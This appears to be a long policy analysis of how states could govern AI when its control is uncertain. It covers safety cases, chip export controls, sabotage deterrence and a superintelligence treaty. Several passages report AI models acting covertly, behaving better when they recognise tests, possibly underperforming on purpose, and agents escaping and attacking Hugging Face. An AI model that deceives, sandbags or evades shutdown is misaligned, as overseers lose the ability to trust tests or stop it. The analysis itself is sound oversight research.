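A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator writes it and the regulator tries to find fault with it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method can fail if nobody looks for faults. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, although it had a safety case. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork.

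*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around it would prevent one, that it would not cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Only the second relies on technical control, so a regulator could approve a weak system that nobody can control if the evidence of its weakness was good.

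Much of that evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as hiding information that a user needs. Training models to reason about rules against deception reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning to remove that belief, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement probably occurred because the models believed they were being tested.

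Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, says the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that Apollo, an outside assessor, found no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Models may recognise tests more often than these remarks indicate, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

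If 30,000 independent tests produce no escape, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the model misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it recognises 95% of the tests. Only 1,500 tests are then informative, and the statistician can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. At that rate, a company that runs 30,000 agents at once could have 60 escapes. The regulator could not correct for this because it would not know how many tests the model had recognised.

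A model's ability to recognise tests most undermines the argument that it would not cause harm even if it could. It also undermines the argument that a model is too weak to cause harm, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly. The argument from control is less affected, because testers can instruct or train a model to attack the safeguards as hard as it can and see whether they hold, without having to learn what the model would do by choice. OpenAI did something like this before it resumed training in October, and its agents broke out. The method still requires the attacker in the test to be as good as the system that will later run behind the safeguards.

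### What a licence needs

Some proposals make control an explicit condition of approval. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that a regulator score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on five measures, including how reliably people can override it and shut it down. A system that fell below the threshold on any measure would get no licence. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to pass, so that uncertainty counts against the applicant. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. A model that recognised the standard tests could get a wrongly high score with a narrow interval.

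Licensing does not in itself require controllable systems. A regulator can refuse a licence without evidence, and can sensibly grant one if it can measure what a system is able and likely to do. But for capable agents, measurement and control are hard to separate. The regulator has to contain an agent to test it safely, and once an agent is clearly able to do great harm, the regulator will usually want proof that the safeguards around it would hold. If developers cannot supply that proof, the regulator must either ban the most capable agents or approve them on weak evidence. It may well approve them if it is under pressure from companies whose income depends on those agents.

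### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? The EU acts on whoever puts a model on its market, wherever the company is based. The state laws act on a few large developers, so a smaller company with a dangerous model could escape most of their duties.

2. What must that person be able to do? Publishing a framework, keeping records and reporting known incidents take no control over a model. Reducing the risk of loss of control does, unless the company chooses to hold the model back.

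3. What must the state be able to see? It needs to see what companies run internally, and for that it still relies largely on their own reports. To approve a system, it would also need tests that the system cannot recognise, or evidence that does not depend on the system's behaving naturally.

4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? A review before release can, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing. A licence would have to cover training and internal tests to come early enough.

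5. What happens if the system works against its operator? It may pass the tests on which a licence depends, and hide the incidents that the operator has to report. The regulator could still order a recall, which would work only if the operator could find and stop every copy.

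## Chip export controls and limits on computing power

Governments can regulate compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, without first finding out how a model behaves. Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested, but its behaviour does not affect how many chips its developer owns. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions are meant to preserve a US lead over China, so they are better evidence on whether a state can limit access to compute than on whether such limits make AI safer.

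### Why compute is easier to govern than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, on which AI also depends, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training an advanced system is hard to do in secret because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill data centres and draw a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas an algorithm spreads by copying. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

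The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect supply worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, though advanced chips are the closest equivalent.

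In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading systems grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. They also acknowledge that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and say that readers are right to be suspicious.

A state can use compute to see who is training large models, to limit who can train them, or to cut off a system that is already running. The first two require information about chips and the people who own or rent them. Cutting off a system also requires someone who controls the machines it runs on.

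### Seeing who trains

Companies that rent out compute can report their largest customers to the government. They know how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Heim and colleagues explain that chips serving customers need constant traffic, while chips used for training usually read data stored nearby. A data centre operator can therefore often tell the two uses apart, even if they look the same from outside the building. The difference is less clear when a company trains agents with live internet access, as OpenAI did until its September pause.

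Governments don't yet have this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Analysts can only roughly estimate China's total compute. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at the equivalent of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. By October the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, put it at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the difference is probably real growth.

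### The American rules in late 2026

The US government imposed the first broad restrictions in October 2022. It tightened them a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce this. Chinese companies could then legally rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

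In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set the terms a month later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau considers each application separately. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an American laboratory must test a sample, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

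The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Reuters reports, though far fewer may have arrived. Beijing discourages companies from buying American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, although it has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

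Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing performance than about 750 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and the government will assume the worst if the data centre refuses to answer. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American buyers.

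Chips already abroad can need authorisation too, if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies on that scale (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already do so have until February 2027 to get a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that treating a cloud service as an export raises difficult questions of definition. The new rule avoids some of them by applying the licence requirement to the chips.

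It has two large gaps. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out, and it exempts chips used only to recommend products or content. Officials may struggle to check that ByteDance, which runs TikTok but also builds AI models, uses the exempted chips only for recommendations.

Congress may tighten export controls further. In early December, leaders of both chambers agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable.

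### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. It is 90% confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells. The detection rate is the largest unknown, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also notes a large gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in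 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Being able to detect a data centre does not help much unless someone inspects it. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, though it expected to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. In December 2025 one officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the officer saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China.

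### What the controls have changed

China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This could be because compute matters less than supporters of the controls assume, but Chinese developers have also had a lot of American compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24% of China's compute in 2026 and smuggled chips supply 22%. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, cited by ChinaTalk, found signs that four Chinese companies trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could have got only by renting or smuggling.

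Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warned that each new generation of American models gives Chinese developers more to copy. China rejects American accusations that its developers use distillation maliciously. Chip controls do nothing to stop distillation, although a company still needs chips to run the resulting model for many users.

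The controls have made compute scarcer in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models partly because of limited access to compute, limited capital and government policy. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, so the size of the controls' effect on those models is uncertain.

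In January 2025, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that export controls work slowly, through the long-term supply of chips, and could matter more as training runs get larger. ChinaTalk has since modelled the November rule and estimated that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of frontier compute by slightly more than a month. Stopping half would delay them by five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because of distillation and possibly stolen models.

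Delaying China does not limit AI in general. Mint reports that the chips Chinese customers lose in Malaysia may go to American companies. The agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to American companies. To slow frontier AI as a whole, a government would have to restrict its own companies as well, or agree on a cap by treaty.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

Laws, including those of the EU and California, often use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models or companies to cover. The unenforced American rule of January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The November 2026 rule removed that requirement.

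A fixed compute limit covers less over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. In three years, the requirement would be 27 times smaller if it fell threefold a year, and 216 times smaller if it fell sixfold a year.

| | Training compute needed | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
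| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10 years |
| In three years, at threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 143 days |
| In three years, at sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 18 days |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. It uses 750 chips because a foreign data centre may provide roughly that many to Chinese companies without triggering the November rule. That amount of compute is too little to train such a model today, but could be enough in three years. Faster chips would not increase the compute allowed, since the rule is based on performance rather than the number of chips, but better training methods would allow more to be done with it.

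Estimates of the actual rate vary. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach a set level of image recognition had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold fall each year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every 8 months, or 2.8-fold a year, using data up to 2023. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Over three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of almost 150 at the fast end and 6 at the slow end. Amodei guessed fourfold a year in January 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found rates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Threefold is therefore near the middle of these estimates, and sixfold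 is a fast case.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement came from methods that save far more compute at large scale than at small scale. If so, a developer with few chips benefits less than one would expect from the averages.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless models and small developers. Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

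### Will the most capable systems still need the most compute?

Heim and colleagues reply that efficiency also helps the leading developers. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the few companies with the most chips will build the most capable ones, and a state can govern those companies through compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding supports this, since it suggests that the largest developers gain most from better methods.

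The reply is convincing about the frontier. A threshold that tracks the largest training runs would still cover the companies doing the newest and least understood work, which are the most likely to encounter a new danger first. But some abilities remain dangerous even after better models exist. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do harm, although a better model may help the hospital defend itself. For abilities like this, compute limits lengthen the time between the first developer reaching them and others catching up. Whether that is enough depends on what people do in that time, such as repairing the software that the model could attack.

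### Checks built into chips

Governments could enforce these limits better if chips transmitted information about themselves, and the simplest proposal is to verify a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's secret key to fake its position.

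Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia said tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Yet Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, and a year later it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use such software. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though smugglers have not yet had much reason to attack the system.

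Location checks would have caught the servers that went from the warehouse to China, but not a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. Inspectors would need other methods to learn what a chip is computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check that the recorded training produces the model in the snapshot. Inspectors would also need to know where most of the chips are, since a developer could otherwise train on hidden ones.

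Heim and colleagues discuss chips that can connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make them useless for large training runs. They also discuss a shared "start switch" that several parties would have to approve. No such chips existed when they wrote, and Sastry and colleagues say that some of the proposed mechanisms still need fundamental research.

All of these checks require technical control of chips, which is a more familiar engineering problem than technical control of AI. The checks could still fail, because the chip's owner has physical access to it and could use capable AI agents to look for security flaws.

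### Cutting off a system that is running

An operator can stop an AI system without its cooperation by cutting the power to its machines. The operator needs a complete list of the machines and someone able and willing to switch them off. OpenAI's list was incomplete in July 2026, when its shutdown missed one version of the research model.

Once Nvidia has sold a chip, an export rule can threaten its owner with penalties and stop future deliveries, but it provides no way to switch the chip off. Mint reports that some data centre companies in Southeast Asia wrote contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. Such a cutoff works on a customer in a known building and requires the data centre's cooperation.

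An operator cannot cut off an AI system that is running on hardware the operator does not control. The agents in the July attack ran code on Hugging Face's machines, but the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still stop them. If the agents had copied a model to hijacked machines, as Amodei fears future agents might, OpenAI could not have shut off those copies. The authorities would have had to find the owner of each machine. Once a developer publishes a model, it likewise cannot shut off the copies that others run on their own machines.

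The need for computing power limits where an AI system can run. The largest models need servers with several advanced chips, which most hijacked computers don't have, so a state that knew where those servers were would know where to look first for a copy. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so enforcing a limit of 750 H100s would not reveal it. Greater efficiency will also let smaller machines run models as capable as today's best.

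### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? It acts on chipmakers, exporters and data centres, most of which do not develop frontier models. There are few chipmakers, but the smuggling cases involve shell companies that can disappear and reopen under another name.

2. What must that person be able to do? An exporter must know who is buying and be able to refuse. It needs no control over any AI system, although tracing the real owner of a customer's customer can be difficult.

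3. What must the state be able to see? It must know where chips are and who uses them. To enforce a cap on training, it must also know what they are computing, and no government can yet verify that from the chips themselves.

4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? Withholding chips acts before training begins, which is earlier than a licence to release a model. It also acts slowly, because a company can keep using the chips it already has.

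5. What happens if the system works against its operator? A state that has prevented a training run has no system to contend with. Once a system is running, the state depends on whoever commands the hardware, and if the system has taken over that hardware, the state has to find the machines and disconnect them itself.

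## Deterrence between states by threat of sabotage

Export controls can slow a rival country's AI projects but cannot stop one that already has its chips. A state could instead threaten to disable such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out this idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. Each could sabotage the other's project, and each would hold back because it expected sabotage in return. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

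Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the project fails either way. The victim might still blame the wrong country.

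### From espionage to physical attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly drastic measures. A state would start with the milder ones, giving its rival a chance to back down.

1. Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building and how far it has got. They need sources on a laboratory's staff or a way into its computers, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories very poor. All the later steps depend on this one, because a state has to know which project to attack and when.
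2. A recruited insider or a hacker secretly tampers with the training, so that it produces a poor model. This takes lasting access and a fault that the developer cannot trace. Covert sabotage is less likely than an open attack to start a war, but it is also a weak warning. A developer who mistakes the damage for bad luck will simply try again.
3. The state openly uses a cyberattack to shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply. It must have found weaknesses in those systems beforehand, and it must be ready for the rival to respond in kind.
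4. The state destroys data centres with missiles or bombs. The largest data centres are hard to hide, because they are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. But the attacker needs weapons that can reach them, and must believe that the rival will not answer with war. The three authors treat this as a last resort. They want states to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

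*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the ladder works only if laboratories are secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that a rival state can no longer watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to protect their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with other rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that companies protect their most capable models from theft, because many of the defences that keep out thieves also keep out foreign spies.

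### How likely sabotage has to be

A simple model gives an idea of how good a threat must be. Suppose a government values winning at V and must spend C on the project whether or not it succeeds. If a rival sabotages the project, the government wins nothing and suffers a further loss L, such as wrecked data centres. If q is the chance of successful sabotage, the government can expect the project to bring it

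(1 − q)V − qL − C.

Not starting the project brings it nothing, so the threat deters the government when this amount is below zero. That is the case when

q > (V − C) / (V + L).

With V = 100, C = 10 and L = 20, the right-hand side is 90/120, or 0.75, so the rival must have more than a 75% chance of success.

That standard is hard to meet because the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack and then succeed. If each of these is 90% likely given the one before, q is only about 0.73. Repeated attacks improve the odds. If a rival could make four independent attempts before the project finished, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 0.76.

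The model assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND dispute this, arguing in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote that a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If a state loses G by giving up, the threshold rises to (V − C + G) / (V + L). When G is 20, the same as the loss from sabotage, the threshold is 0.92. When G is 30, it reaches 1, and no threat of sabotage is enough to make the state give up.

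Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state that races regardless. They can steer it away from the riskiest methods, force it to spend money on defences, and reveal its intentions. That is a weaker benefit than deterrence, since the project goes ahead. A better answer is that a state loses much less by giving up if its rival gives up too. But each side would then have to check that the other had stopped, and the two might prefer to agree on a prohibition rather than rely on threats.

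### When a government fears its own system

The value of winning, V, depends on whether a government thinks it could control the AI it had built. Suppose the government values winning and keeping control at 100, and winning but losing control at −100. V is then the average of these two values, weighted by how likely the government thinks each outcome is.

| Chance of losing control, in the government's view | V | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
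|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 60 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 20 | 0.25 |
| 45% | 10 | 0 |

At 45%, the government has nothing to gain from the project even if nobody threatens it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Deterrence becomes easier to use as governments lose confidence that AI systems can be technically controlled. Fear of an uncontrolled system also makes a rival's threat of sabotage more believable, because such a system would endanger the rival too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that an uncontrolled system would alarm even the allies of the country building it.

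However, deterrence depends on whether the government believes it can control its system. An overconfident government is as hard to deter as one that can control its system, and research that made control look more achievable would raise V again. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump, who would make the decision for the United States, called the technology "almost completely good" the same month, though he also said that people had to watch it.

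### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask whether MAIM is a prediction about what states will do or advice on what they should do. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will want to sabotage a rival that comes close to superintelligence, and advise turning that impulse into an orderly system of warnings, talks and inspections. They offer little evidence for the prediction. They point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks, but preparing an attack is a much smaller decision than carrying one out against a nuclear power.

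A state also needs to know how far its rival has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. If the state underestimates its rival, it acts too late, and if it overestimates its rival, it may attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least proposes remedies, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They are right about the race, but most of their remedies do not exist yet. Even OpenAI was slow to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer. It could more easily detect that a very large project was under way than tell how far the project had got.

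Red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, are another weak point. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI), calls them unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines if necessary.

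They add that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, but AI takes over research gradually, so a government could cross the red line without either side being sure it had.

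MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Bombs can destroy chips, but not what researchers have learned. A developer can also keep copies of a model's parameters in several places and spread its chips over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware from fragile supply chains, and that protecting all of it would slow them down.

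Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. A delay could still be valuable if it gave governments time to negotiate.

The most serious danger is that a threat leads to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may help defenders detect covert sabotage and that large projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. States would then have only the threat of missiles left, which it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger too, and concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war to falling hopelessly behind. They think clear warnings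 at each step would make miscalculation less likely. Warnings could help, but a government finds it harder to back down once it has publicly announced what it will attack.

### A threat to a government, not to an AI system

A government can give in to a threat of sabotage only if it can halt the threatened project. In the United States, private companies run the frontier projects, and the White House accord gives no official the power to stop them. A president who wanted to comply would first need legal authority over the companies, as well as people able to enforce an order, which is a form of institutional control. If a system was already running, the government would also need a way to shut it down.

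The threat of sabotage influences officials because they care about their country's safety and power. An AI system with its own aims might not care about either. Bargaining with such a system would be a different proposal, because the system itself would need a reason to keep its side of the deal.

If a state carried out its threat by destroying a data centre with a missile, it would stop any AI system running there, even one the operator could not shut down. In this narrow sense, an attack could substitute for technical control, provided that no copy of the system was running elsewhere. But lesser forms of sabotage could make AI systems harder to control. A hacker who corrupts training data to weaken a model might also make it less predictable, and an attack on a data centre's computers could disable the software that monitors the agents running there.

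### The US-China incident channel and dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents, but the published terms of their talks do not mention sabotage. American and Chinese teams discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the White House statement calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

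Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

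Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in might not meet that threshold.

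Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. China's account refers to keeping AI under human control but sets out no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, but neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check.

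The two governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December there was no public report that it had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year.

An incident channel could make it less likely that a government mistakes an AI accident for sabotage and retaliates. If an American company's escaped agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, if Washington knew about the escape and Beijing believed the explanation. MAIM would also require each government to know how far the other's AI projects have advanced, and the channel does not provide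 that information.

### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? It acts on governments, which must then direct their companies. It has little hold over a government that has no AI project to lose.

2. What must that government be able to do? It must be able to order a halt and enforce it. It must also convince its rival that the project has really stopped, or the rival may attack anyway.

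3. What must the state be able to see? It must see a rival's progress clearly enough to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, which takes more than knowing where the rival's data centres are.

4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? It can, because the threat comes before anyone has built superintelligence. An actual attack might also come in time, but it could start a war whose damage nobody could undo.

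5. What happens if the system works against its operator? The threat gives the operator's government a stronger reason to stop the system, but no new means of doing so. A rival could destroy the machines it runs on, if it knew where all of them were.

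## A treaty that would forbid building superintelligence

Two governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree to give up their own instead of threatening to sabotage each other's. The strongest supporters of such an agreement believe that nobody can control superintelligence and that states must therefore forbid anyone to build it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

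### Is superintelligence uncontrollable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people lose control of a system as they let it decide more. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. One car obeys literally and brakes in the middle of the motorway. A second interprets the order and waits for a safe place to stop. A third infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A fourth takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy concludes that no level of autonomy offers both full control and full safety. The trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, since any of the four cars could also have an emergency brake.

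He also argues that people cannot predict everything a smarter system will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. This is true of individual decisions. A chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move, but can predict that it will win. The player can also predict that it will never move a bishop like a knight, because the software rejects illegal moves. Limits enforced from outside a system do not require anyone to predict its individual decisions, but they are much harder to set for an agent on the internet.

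Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets out what control would have to include in *Control Inversion* (2025). He lists five properties of meaningful human control:

1. Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
2. Goal modification: they can change its aims.
3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will not cross.
4. Decision override: they can reverse or block particular decisions.
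5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

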